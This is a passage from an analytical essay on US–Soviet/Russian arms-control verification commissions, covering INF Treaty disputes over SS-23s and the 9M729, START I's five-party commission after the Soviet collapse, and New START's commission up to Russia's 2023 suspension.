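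The commission deserves part of the credit, because it had written the rules for the machine and one of its delegates led the talks. But the experts settled the matter only after a protest to the foreign minister, and they did so at the factory, not in Geneva. The problem was also easy to solve, since the Soviets had opened the canister when Peterson asked, which suggests that they objected to the machine and were not hiding an SS-20.

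### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

A second dispute began in the same month and lasted much longer. American officers driving through East Germany photographed what they took to be a battalion of SS-23 missiles with East German markings, the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported. The treaty banned the SS-23, and the Soviet Union had said in October 1989 that it had destroyed all of its own. When Washington asked for an explanation, Soviet officials said they had sent missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. It later turned out that they had sent 24 to each country, 72 in total.

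The Soviets argued that they had transferred the missiles to countries outside the treaty before signing it. Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, conceded in a scathing statement, *The SS-23 Issue*, that transfers before the signing would not technically have broken the treaty, but complained that Moscow had hidden facts the Senate needed when it voted. In 1991 the US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably also broken the rules on destroying the missiles' re-entry vehicles.

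American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by Soviet allies. According to a Senate report quoted by Hafemeister, this was partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's own Pershing I missiles. A direct question would at least have forced the Soviets to disclose the transfers or lie about them.

The SVC was badly placed to solve this problem because the missiles belonged to countries outside the treaty, and Moscow was losing its influence over them. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), Bulgaria and Slovakia still had fewer than ten each in 1997 and apparently rejected an American request that July to give them up. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* says that countries in the region destroyed their own stocks of short-range missiles between 1991 and 2002, and that each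 government made its own decision.

### Thirteen years without a session

The SVC was still productive in November 1998, when delegates from the United States and four former Soviet republics signed seven agreements at its 21st session. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements* (1998) quotes an American official who said the delegates were working together "very smoothly and cooperatively". The commission lost most of its routine business when the right to inspect ended in May 2001, and it stopped meeting after a session in October 2003.

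Mikhail Ulyanov, a senior Russian arms control official, later blamed the United States for curtailing the commission's work. In Sputnik's *Russia Welcomes US Offer to Hold Special INF Treaty Commission in November* (2016), he said Russian questions about American drones and target missiles had been "stalled" since 2001. Russia could have called a session itself but had not.

During these years Russian leaders turned against the treaty. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments* (2019), Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart in October 2004 that Russia wanted to leave it. In February 2007 he raised the possibility of both countries leaving, and the United States declined. Russia's main complaint was that other countries could build missiles that the treaty barred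 Russia from having. President Vladimir Putin said in 2016 that almost all of Russia's neighbours had such missiles, while none of America's neighbours made them. In 2007 the two governments called on other countries to give up these missiles, without success. The SVC's mandate included improving the treaty's "viability", but neither government convened it to discuss Russia's complaint, which plainly threatened the treaty.

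### How Russia tested the missile

The 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8, is a ground-launched cruise missile. The Russian design bureau Novator probably began developing it by the mid-2000s. Outsiders know about its testing mainly from the US government, which says Russia took advantage of an exception in the treaty. The exception let a country test a naval cruise missile from land, to any distance, if it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests.

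According to the United States, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at the Kapustin Yar test range, to distances well over 500 kilometres, and later from a mobile launcher, to distances below 500 kilometres. The first series could pass for tests of a naval missile, and the second for tests of the shorter-range Iskander cruise missile, which Russia was developing at the same site. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a ground-launched missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, so keeping some flights short did not make the missile lawful.

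American analysts took years to make this connection. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017) dates the first tests to 2008. Rose Gottemoeller, then an under secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the United States "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched. By late 2011 the Obama administration had concluded that the tests violated the treaty and was briefing Congress. It first raised the matter with Russia in May 2013, told its NATO allies in January 2014 and published its finding that July.

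Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. Gottemoeller's explanation is plausible for the years before 2011, but it does not explain why officials waited about another eighteen months to ask Moscow after they had reached a conclusion.

### The sessions of 2016 and 2017

President Obama wrote to Putin about the finding in July 2014, and experts from the two countries met outside the SVC that September and again in April 2015. According to *U.S. to Press Russia on INF Dispute* (Reif, 2016), the United States was reluctant to convene the commission because it preferred direct, high-level talks. Washington asked for a session only in the autumn of 2016, when American officials had begun to worry that Russia was building more missiles than it needed for tests.

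The SVC held its 30th session in Geneva on 15 and 16 November 2016. In a two-sentence announcement, the State Department gave the place, dates and delegations and said the two sides had discussed compliance. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that the department said it had nothing to add. The Congressional Research Service reports that the two sides made no progress. It also cites press accounts that Russia moved one unit with the new missile from the test range to an operational base in December. Two days of talks were unlikely to stop a deployment so close to completion.

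On 8 December 2017 the Trump administration announced sanctions on two Russian companies and research into an American missile of the banned range. The treaty permitted such research as long as nobody built or flew the missile. TASS's *New US sanctions likely to derail SVC's meeting on INF Treaty* (2017) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, warned that the sanctions might derail the commission's next session. Russia still attended that session, the 31st and the last known, which ran from 12 to 14 December. BelTA's *Belarus discusses implementation of Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Geneva* (2017) confirms that all five parties took part.

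Experts met twice more outside the commission, in June 2018 and January 2019. Between those meetings, President Donald Trump announced in October that he would end the treaty, and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach in December. At the January meeting, the Americans handed over a written list of steps Russia could take to comply, but the Russians would not discuss them. On 2 February, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

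### Enough detail to identify, too little to prove

For years Russia said it did not know which missile the United States meant. The United States published almost nothing about its evidence, and the State Department believed Russia kept asking for more evidence to learn how American intelligence had detected the tests. Graybeal had foreseen the same difficulty over telemetry in 1979.

By 2017, however, Washington said it had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies that developed and built the system. It had also told Moscow that the missile was neither of the two that outside analysts most often suspected. With this information, Russia could have identified the missile from its own records, so its claim of ignorance is hard to believe.

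The Arms Control Association's *Next Steps on U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016) argued that secrecy about the missile made denial easier for Russia and made it harder for American allies to apply pressure. In late November 2017 a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged it existed but said it could not reach the banned ranges.

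Publishing the missile's name had changed the Russian position after four and a half years. The two governments were now arguing about how far a known missile could fly, which engineers could at least try to measure. Washington might have reached this point earlier by releasing the name sooner, but outsiders cannot tell whether that would have endangered an intelligence source.

### Russia's complaints about the United States

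Russia brought three complaints of its own to the 2016 session. The most serious concerned Aegis Ashore, the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. Their launchers resemble US Navy shipboard launchers, which can hold cruise missiles as well as interceptors, and Russia said the land-based ones could too. The United States replied that the sites complied with the treaty and that it had explained why, but it did not repeat the explanation in its 2019 report. The treaty's test was whether anyone had used that type of launcher for a ground-launched missile, so launches from ships would not obviously count. Still, Russian satellites could not see what was inside the tubes, so Moscow's concern was reasonable.

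Russia's second complaint was that the rockets the United States used as targets in missile defence tests were too similar to banned missiles. The United States said that using them was lawful. The treaty did not cover rockets that had never been designed or tested to deliver weapons.

Russia also argued that armed drones were equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States replied that a drone takes off, flies its mission and comes back, like any other aircraft. The treaty measured range to "the point of impact", which supports the American reading.

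The State Department called the Russian charges baseless and treated them as a diversion. They were certainly useful to Moscow for that purpose, but Russia had raised concerns about the drones and targets in 2001, years before the United States complained about the 9M729.

### Proposals to show the missile

In January 2018 Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, suggested a way to test Russia's denial (*Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, 2018). The two governments would use the SVC to agree on procedures, and Russia would then exhibit a 9M729 to American technical experts. The experts would want to know the size of its fuel tanks, which would help them calculate its range. The procedures could protect secrets unrelated to range. In return, Russian experts would visit the sites in Romania and Poland and open some of the launchers to check that they held only interceptors,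 and they could repeat the visits if necessary.

Pifer's main precedent was the dispute over the size of Soviet nuclear tests, one of the charges in Reagan's 1984 report. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure one of its underground explosions with a cable buried nearby. The measurements helped the two sides agree on better verification, and the United States dropped its accusation in 1990.

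That precedent also shows why Russia might refuse. The Soviet Union had let the Americans take measurements that helped clear it. An exhibition of the 9M729 would have helped Russia only if the American accusation was wrong. Pifer wrote that if the fuel tanks were too large, Russia would have to destroy every missile of that type to return to compliance.

Russia held a display of its own on 23 January 2019, at a military park outside Moscow. The United States and most of its NATO allies stayed away. Washington said that a display could not account for the long flights it had already detected from the fixed launcher, and Russia refused to answer questions about those flights. The two sides had not first agreed on measurements in the SVC, as Pifer had proposed, and no American expert measured the fuel tanks. But by staying away, the Americans lost a chance to ask for measurements in front of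 an audience.

Stronger evidence about the missile's range came from the war in Ukraine. *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) cites Ukrainian officials as saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025 and twice in 2022. One reportedly flew 1,200 kilometres. These claims come from Russia's enemy in the war, and Russia could have changed the missile after 2019, but a flight of that length is hard to reconcile with what Moscow told the commission's members.

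### Whether an earlier session would have helped

Using the SVC in 2013 or 2014 would probably not have saved the treaty. For a decade, Russian leaders had wanted to leave it, and they gave American officials the same denials in every forum. Relations also worsened sharply after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* argues that Russia's compliance record has closely followed the wider security climate, which would leave a commission little influence of its own.

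The Americans had a better opportunity between 2008 and 2011, while they were still unsure what they were seeing. They could have asked, without alleging a violation, what Russia was testing from the fixed launcher, as their predecessors had asked about new silos in the 1970s. Russia might well have answered that it was a naval missile, which would have become awkward once the same missile flew from a mobile launcher. But asking would also have revealed that the Americans were watching the tests, and Russia might have hidden the later ones better.

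By then, however, asking would have meant reviving a commission that had not met for years, which would itself have looked like an accusation. Two guaranteed sessions a year, as in the SCC, would have removed that obstacle and obliged the United States to keep hearing Russia's complaints about drones and targets. Russia might still have built the missile, but it would have faced the question when it had only test missiles to give up, rather than the several battalions it had by the end of 2018, according to the State Department.

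## Working with more than two members: START I after the Soviet collapse

Only two states had signed the INF Treaty, but the break-up of the Soviet Union brought the number of delegations at the SVC's last sessions to five. The break-up caused the most trouble for START I because it left the Soviet side's weapons divided among Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. The JCIC had already started work by then. The first entry in the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* dates from 19 December 1991, about a week before the Soviet Union dissolved. A "Soviet Component" issued half of that entry, which covers labels for the parking sites of rail-mobile missiles.

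### The Lisbon Protocol

In January 1992 President Yeltsin declared Russia "the legal successor to the USSR" in carrying out international obligations, according to the law journal article *Arms Control Agreements* (1993). The simplest solution would have been to make Russia the only party to START I besides the United States and treat Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as "basing countries". The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, says the governments considered this. It would have avoided any suggestion that the three states owned the nuclear weapons on their soil, in conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the three objected that the plan did not properly recognise their independence.

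On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, ministers from all five countries signed a protocol that made the four successor states parties to START I. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". The protocol set no date because Ukraine said it could not commit its parliament to one. The three also promised, in separate, legally binding letters, to eliminate all nuclear weapons on their territory within seven years of START I taking effect. They made this promise in letters because they would not accept a protocol that treated them differently from Russia.

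For most practical purposes, the protocol still treated the four successor states as one side. The treaty's limits applied to their combined forces. The United States could make ten warhead inspections a year, divided among the four countries as it chose, and the four shared ten inspections in the United States. They split the costs among themselves, and the United States had no say in the division. English and Russian remained the only working languages, so the JCIC did not have to write every document in five languages.

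### Who had to sign

The protocol let the four states decide how to take part in the JCIC. On 23 October 1992 all five delegations signed rules for a larger commission, the first text in the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Agreements*. A session could open once the United States and one other party had agreed on a date, and those two could also sign an agreement. The United States then sent the text to the absent parties, and each had 30 days to accept it or object.

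A party that did neither was considered to have consented. Any signatory could rule this out for a particular agreement, but it had to give its reasons. A party that objected had to attend the next session unless the parties had resolved the objection by then, so it could not hold up an agreement indefinitely without attending. No agreement took effect until all five had consented, though the signatories could observe it temporarily if it left treaty rights unchanged.

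Two members could settle a matter between themselves if no other member objected, but one of the two had to be the United States. Similarly, the United States could call an urgent special session about a successor state's compliance, and a successor state could call one about American compliance, but Ukraine could not use this procedure to complain about Russia.

The parties also agreed that a state which had consented by silence did not have to carry out the practical work in an agreement, and would not be responsible if the signatories failed to do so. This probably made it easier for a small delegation to let an agreement pass without studying it closely.

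The table shows who initialled joint statements 2 to 20, which date from October 1992 to September 1995.

| Initialled by | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| All five parties | 7 | What to tell inspectors when they arrive |
| The United States and three successor states | 3 | How to mark training missiles so that inspectors can recognise them |
| The United States and two successor states | 4 | Refuelling inspectors' aircraft in Alaska |
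| The United States and one successor state | 5 | American monitoring equipment at a missile factory |

The smallest groups usually formed around a particular site or missile. In April 1993 the United States and Russia initialled a statement on the equipment American monitors would use at Votkinsk. Six months later the United States and Ukraine initialled a nearly identical statement for the factory at Pavlograd, and Russia only had to consent. But parties sometimes stayed out of matters that concerned them. Ukraine did not initial the statement on training missiles, although it covered a type Ukraine had on its territory.

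Belarus and Kazakhstan had very small delegations. A leaked American cable republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop (2005) lists one Belarusian counsellor and two Kazakh diplomats at a session in October 2005, all from their countries' missions in Geneva. Some business did not need all five governments. According to Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005), Russia settled an understanding on ground transport by exchanging letters with the United States and, separately, with Belarus.

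### Successor states in the SVC and the SCC

The SVC took in new members less formally, and membership depended in practice on which states attended. The US government considered all 12 non-Baltic former Soviet republics to be parties to the INF Treaty, but only the same four took an active part in the commission.

The four successor states took part in the SCC's work from 1993, according to the Acronym Institute, but nobody had formally settled which of them were parties to the ABM Treaty. The only working ABM system was at Moscow, but Russia could not take over the treaty alone because several early-warning radars and an ABM test range were outside Russia, according to an official explanation published by the Federation of American Scientists (1997).

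On 26 September 1997 the five governments signed a memorandum that made all four states successors to the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* shows that the four would share one ABM deployment area and 15 launchers at test ranges. They could transfer ABM equipment among themselves, despite the treaty's ban on giving it to other countries. New rules for the SCC, signed the same day, gave each party its own commissioner and deputy.

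All five states had to approve the memorandum before it could take effect. Critics in the US Senate feared that each new party would gain a veto over changes to the treaty. Supporters replied that Russia, not the three smaller states, had been the hardest partner to deal with in the SCC. Clinton and Yeltsin treated the talks as mainly a matter between their two countries. In a joint statement printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), they credited the smaller states with helping to finish one part of the agreements on theatre missile defence, then told their own experts to complete the rest.

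Russia and Ukraine both approved the memorandum, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate. It therefore never confirmed the status of the successor states, which sat in the SCC until the ABM Treaty ended. The commission could work without that confirmation because it only needed governments willing to attend, but the uncertainty gave the treaty's opponents another argument against it.

### The JCIC's output

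The JCIC produced far more published rules than the SCC had. The U.S. Department of Defense lists agreements up to number 55, and the parties signed a 56th in October 2009. The commission's joint statements had reached number 38 by June 2005, and from 1996 it numbered those on the boundaries of missile bases separately. Its 30th session closed in May 2007. Some sessions had more than one part, such as the 27th, which met in the spring and autumn of 2005. These figures are minimums because the published records may be incomplete.

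Most of the commission's agreements and joint statements dealt with routine maintenance of the treaty. One clause of the second agreement replaced one Russian word for "any" with another. A joint statement specified the holes and notches that would distinguish a training missile from a real one. At least eight agreements dealt with telemetry, and four with radiation detectors. Only the third agreement, which corrected the coordinates of missile sites, is withheld from the official texts.

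By the time START I took effect in December 1994, the commission had issued 18 joint statements, including instructions inspectors would need on their first visits.

The commission also used carefully worded statements to close compliance questions. In December 1995 the United States said it had "no further questions" about a rail-mobile missile base at Bershet', on the understanding that Russia would not keep missiles or support equipment on certain tracks missing from the site diagram. This was safer than how the SCC had closed the question of launch-control silos in 1977, because the statement recorded what conduct would reopen the matter.

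### Counting warheads under covers

START I assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. To check this number, inspectors looked at the front section of a missile and counted the reentry vehicles, the bodies that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere. The inspected country could cover these to hide their design, but the covers were not supposed to prevent an accurate count.

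The United States and Russia each complained about how the other handled missile inspections. In 1998, Russian newspapers said Moscow had accused the United States of refusing complete inspections of its Trident II submarine missiles (Arms Control Association, 1998). Washington objected that some Russian warhead covers were too large. Each side wanted to protect its own warhead designs while seeing more of the other's missiles.

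The parties first settled a dispute about the SS-18, a large Russian missile that START I counted as carrying ten warheads. Inspectors found twelve objects on its front section, and Russia said the two smaller ones were not reentry vehicles. In 1995 the commission had confirmed that the inspected country could use a radiation detector to show that an object was not nuclear, but this did not fully answer the question, because START I also counted non-nuclear reentry vehicles.

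In August 2003, Russia affirmed that it had no non-nuclear warheads on its SS-18s and did not plan to have any, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003). If that was true, an object that gave off no telltale radiation could not be a warhead. Russian escorts would move the two objects to a pad about 50 metres from the building and measure them there. Instead of answering "yes" or "no" to whether the missile had too many warheads, the inspectors would then put an asterisk in their report and explain the result in a note.

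The United States dealt with the Trident II complaint in a similar way. It gave Russian inspectors a demonstration at Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005, and that November it read an agreed statement to the commission. In the statement, it promised that no Trident II would carry more than eight reentry vehicles while START I was in force (U.S. Department of Defense, *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs*, 2005). At later inspections, American staff would measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. If the average of two measurements was within three centimetres of the figure from the demonstration, the inspectors would write that they had "indirectly confirmed" the limit.

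Russia gave a matching demonstration of its SS-25 in February 2006, and the commission settled the procedure in May 2007. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) required inspectors to measure four dimensions of the cover, which had to be within 5 per cent of the earlier figures. They also sealed a wire threaded through the cover's rear frame, so that nobody could take the frame apart unnoticed. The arrangement would become permanent only if the first inspection under it left the United States with no serious unanswered questions about the count.

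These solutions let inspectors record what they had measured without claiming to have seen under the cover. They took a long time, at least seven years for Trident II, but neither government had to reveal its warheads or admit a violation.

### Mobile launchers and missing data

Other disputes were harder to settle through technical compromise. The treaty counted a mobile missile launcher as soon as it first left the factory, and the country that owned it had to report it within five days. Russia drove some new launchers to a "break-in" area more than 60 miles away without declaring them. The August 2005 noncompliance report, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, said Russia "continues to violate" these rules.

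The same report found a violation in a dispute the United States considered closed. Russia had kept some SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas while it was building those areas. The two countries agreed on temporary arrangements that let American inspectors see the launchers, and Russia later moved them. In the 1970s the SCC had closed similar questions without deciding whether there had been a violation. The JCIC's arrangements ended Russia's practice but did not prevent a finding of violation.

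The report found that Russia had sometimes failed to hand over all the required telemetry material from missile tests. The commission's agreements on telemetry, of which there were at least eight, had evidently not solved the problem. The report also criticised Russia for preventing inspectors from measuring some missile canisters.

Russia and the other parties had their own complaints about American inspection procedures, submarine missile tests, heavy bombers and ICBM launchers, among other things. Some had been under discussion since 1995. The United States judged itself to be in compliance on every point.

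The 2005 report gave more detail on START I than any before it, partly because Congress required the government to identify every open compliance question, in unclassified form where practicable. According to the State Department, American officials consulted Russia in 2003 about long-standing concerns while preparing the report.

### What was still open in December 2009

The next report did not appear until July 2010, although the law required one every year. It said that Russia had kept to START I's central limits, but that some long-standing issues raised in the JCIC were unresolved when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. It did not name the issues. The Moscow Times reported that Gottemoeller described them as minor and said the two sides had agreed to keep them confidential.

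According to a newspaper account in the Atlantic Council's *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance*, the disputes over the movement of mobile missiles and over warhead inspections had been resolved. Of the main American complaints published in 2005, only those about telemetry and canister measurements might still have been open, and the public record does not show whether either was.

Keeping the issues secret may have helped the two governments as they finished one treaty and prepared another, but it also made critics' claims harder to assess. Senator John McCain called Russia's overall compliance record "a matter of significant concern", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says*. Readers could not judge whether the START I disputes justified this, because the US government, which had described similar disputes in 2005, would no longer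 even list them.

### The price of extra members

The smaller states probably added only weeks to the commission's work. An agreement that two parties signed could wait 30 days for the others' consent. For the SS-25 procedure, all the parties had to exchange statements, although only Russia had the missile by then, and the new inspections would begin 45 days later. Washington and Moscow had needed far longer than that to agree on how to measure a cover.

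More people also had to keep secrets. Every party received the agreements, and the four successor states exchanged treaty data among themselves, so they had to promise to follow the treaty's rules on releasing it. However, the Trident II complaint appeared in the Russian press and the delegation lists came from leaked American cables, so the known disclosures are not evidence that the smaller members leaked information.

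An advantage of the larger commission was that it included the governments with authority over the places where much of the destruction had to take place. Of the 158 SS-18 silos destroyed by the end of November 2001, 104 were in Kazakhstan. Belarus and Kazakhstan had met their START I obligations by late 1996, and Ukraine destroyed its last missile silo in October 2001. If only the United States and Russia had been members, they would have had to arrange this work with governments that were outside the commission and had already refused to be treated as mere hosts.

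The rules allowed for a review once a party had no strategic weapons left, but the five-party procedure remained in use. On 21 October 2009, according to Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), the American and Russian representatives signed the 56th agreement, on ending monitoring at Votkinsk. They were in Geneva to negotiate the next treaty, which would have only two parties, but the agreement still needed the consent of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

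## When one side stops attending: New START, 2011 to 2026

New START had only two members, the United States and Russia, and its commission, the BCC, seems to have met on schedule for nine years. By 1 February 2023, the two countries had held 19 BCC meetings, conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications about their weapons, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*. Two meetings a year from 2011 to 2019 would account for 18 of the 19 meetings, and the last was in October 2021. Russia called off the next one, and the commission never met again.

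### Inspections, notifications and telemetry

Most of the treaty's daily business did not need the commission. The two sides exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, for example when a missile went into storage, and twice a year they exchanged figures for their whole forces. Each could make 18 inspections a year and regularly used all of them through 2019, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), a paper by American, German and Russian specialists. At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list showing how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could check only ten missiles a year this way, but a government that falsified a list would risk exposure each time.

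The BCC's published agreements dealt with narrower matters, especially telemetry. The treaty required the two sides to exchange data from missile tests "on a parity basis", but did not specify the number of flights. Under BCC Agreement No. 6, which the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) quotes, they had to discuss this in the commission within the first 120 days of each year. They would then agree on how many launches to cover, mainly from the previous year. If the commission did not meet, the two sides would have no agreed number and would not exchange the data.

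### Fifty-six launch tubes and 41 bombers

The BCC's longest dispute was about weapons the United States had converted instead of scrapping. To get down to the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, the United States altered four launch tubes on each Ohio-class submarine so they could not fire ballistic missiles, and modified some B-52H bombers so they could not carry nuclear weapons. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) gives totals of 56 tubes and 41 bombers.

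Russian officials doubted that the altered tubes were incapable of launching a missile, and said the changes to the bombers were not enough to take them out of the count. They wanted conversions that Russia could confirm for itself. The State Department replied that it had exhibited the converted tubes and bombers, and Russian inspectors could examine them as the treaty allowed.

The table uses the last figures the two countries exchanged, for 1 September 2022. Its third column adds the disputed tubes and bombers to the American totals, assuming that all 41 bombers would count as deployed, with one warhead each under the treaty's rules.

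| Limit | United States | United States with disputed items | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 659 | 700 | 540 |
| 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 897 | 759 |
| 1,550 deployed warheads | 1,420 | 1,461 | 1,549 |

The dispute affected only the limit of 800. The United States was already at that limit, so if Russia was right about even one tube, the United States was over it.

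The Russian question was reasonable. American analysts had worried in the 1970s that Soviet launch-control silos could later become missile launchers, and the US Senate had the same concern about New START. When the Senate approved the treaty in 2010, it called on the president to report every year on any Russian conversion that was shown in the BCC but remained ambiguous.

The commission made some progress. In June 2023 the United States announced that the two sides had worked out additional procedures to address Russia's concern about the tubes, but the bombers remained in dispute. By then Russia had suspended the treaty, so it could not use the new procedures unless it returned to the treaty.

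### From a pandemic pause to a cancelled session

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to stop inspections because of COVID-19. The BCC stopped meeting too, but notifications and data exchanges continued. From mid-2021 the two sides discussed how to restart inspections but did not reach an agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off separate talks on strategic stability.

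That June, Washington decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to carry out an inspection. Within a day, Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection, citing a clause in the treaty's Protocol that let a party temporarily exempt certain facilities. It argued that Western visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States, which gave the Americans "unilateral advantages", but said it was still "fully committed" to the treaty.

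The State Department answered that the clause covered specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any. It said Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and could come on Russian aircraft or commercial flights. The American reading of the clause is more convincing, because under the Russian reading a single notice could end all inspections. A commission could have examined the practical question of whether Russian inspectors could make the journey.

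The two governments scheduled a BCC session in Cairo for 29 November to 6 December 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022), Moscow told Washington on 28 November that it was "unilaterally" postponing the meeting. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* dates the postponement to four days before the session. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said it was "not a cancellation, but a postponement", and that arms control was not immune to events elsewhere, including the war in Ukraine. He also said the decision came from the "political level", so the Russian delegates probably had no say in it.

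The Protocol required a session to be held within 45 days of the requested date. Counting from 29 November, the deadline was 13 January 2023. On 31 January the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to convene the BCC. The Arms Control Association reported that an American official called both violations "easily remedied".

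The State Department also recorded a concern about Russia's compliance with the warhead limit, but did not find a violation. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in September, one below the limit. Without inspections, the United States could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the limit, though it thought Russia was probably still under it at the end of 2022.

On 8 February the Russian Foreign Ministry rejected the findings and said that any concessions to the United States on compliance would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington gave up its hostile policy. It also reaffirmed Russia's "unwavering commitment" to New START. Thirteen days later President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He said Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks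 (Bugos 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*).

The suspension took effect on 28 February. Russia stopped sending data and notifications and continued to refuse inspections and BCC sessions. It promised to stay within the treaty's three numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches in advance under a separate 1988 agreement.

### Whether Russia could suspend the treaty

New START let a party withdraw with notice but had no provision for suspension. That omission did not by itself make Russia's suspension unlawful, because general treaty law lets a state suspend a treaty if the other side has committed a material breach. The United States had accused Russia of a material breach of the INF Treaty before suspending that treaty in 2019.

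The Russian Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds. The first was that the United States was in "material breach". The ministry accused it of violating the numerical limits, evidently because of the converted tubes and bombers, and said that sanctions had "impaired the efficiency" of verification. The second was a "fundamental change of circumstances". The ministry said that the United States, by openly seeking Russia's "strategic defeat", had abandoned the principles about the two countries' security set out in the treaty's preamble.

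Russia also objected on security grounds. It said that Ukraine had tried, with American technical and intelligence help, to strike the bases the Americans wanted to inspect, and it called the inspection requests "openly cynical". According to *Whither New START*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, Moscow argued that inspectors could gather information for further attacks. A government at war has reason to worry about this, and the danger could justify keeping inspectors away from particular bases, but it had no bearing on a meeting of diplomats in Cairo.

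The United States rejected both legal grounds. In a diplomatic note of 14 March 2023, it told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. Every later failure to send data or attend a session would therefore be a further violation.

The American legal case was stronger. Russia had complained about the conversions for years, and in 2021 it agreed to extend the treaty for five years while they were still in dispute. It is hard to see how the same complaint could justify suspension two years later. Russia's argument about changed circumstances was weaker still, because the American policy Russia objected to was largely a response to its own invasion. But the BCC could not have ruled on either argument even if Russia had been willing to attend, and each government acted on its own view of the law.

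The United States took "countermeasures" instead of suspending the treaty. It withheld some of what it owed Russia in order to bring Russia back into compliance, and said that these steps were proportionate and that it would reverse them if Russia complied again. In March it stopped providing its twice-yearly data, though in May it published its main totals as a gesture of openness. On 1 June it stopped sending notifications and said that it would not admit Russian inspectors.

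Neither side was now inspecting, sending notifications or exchanging data under the treaty, though both said they would respect its limits. The main difference was that the United States had promised to resume everything as soon as Russia did, while Russia had made its return depend on the war.

### A duty to meet that nobody could enforce

In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC. Russia promptly refused, saying it had suspended the treaty. The United States could not take this refusal to the commission, because the commission could not meet without Russia. The commission was required to hold two sessions a year, but the United States could not enforce this requirement when Russia was willing to break it.

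The 45-day deadline still had some value because it fixed a date after which the delay was a violation, and the State Department could cite that violation to Congress and to allies. Under the SCC's rule of "reasonable notice", Moscow could have kept saying that it had only postponed the meeting. But the deadline could not force Russia to meet, and Washington's other options, such as countermeasures or withdrawal, would have reduced what was left of the treaty.

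The refusal also stopped telemetry exchanges, and none took place in 2024. Notifications and data exchanges did not depend on a meeting. They continued while the commission was not meeting in 2020, and for three months after Russia called off the Cairo session, until Moscow separately decided to end them.

A more serious problem arose over warheads. In its report for 2024, the State Department said that Russia had probably been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads for much of the year, and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would observe the limits, but declined to discuss the American concern or provide information that might have eased it.

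The two countries had created the first commission in 1972 for ambiguous situations like this one. Small fluctuations in the number of warheads can have innocent causes, such as a submarine returning from maintenance, and notifications would have helped explain them. Satellites could not settle the matter. According to the Deep Cuts Commission, they can count silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers with high confidence, but inspections were the main check on how many warheads each missile carried.

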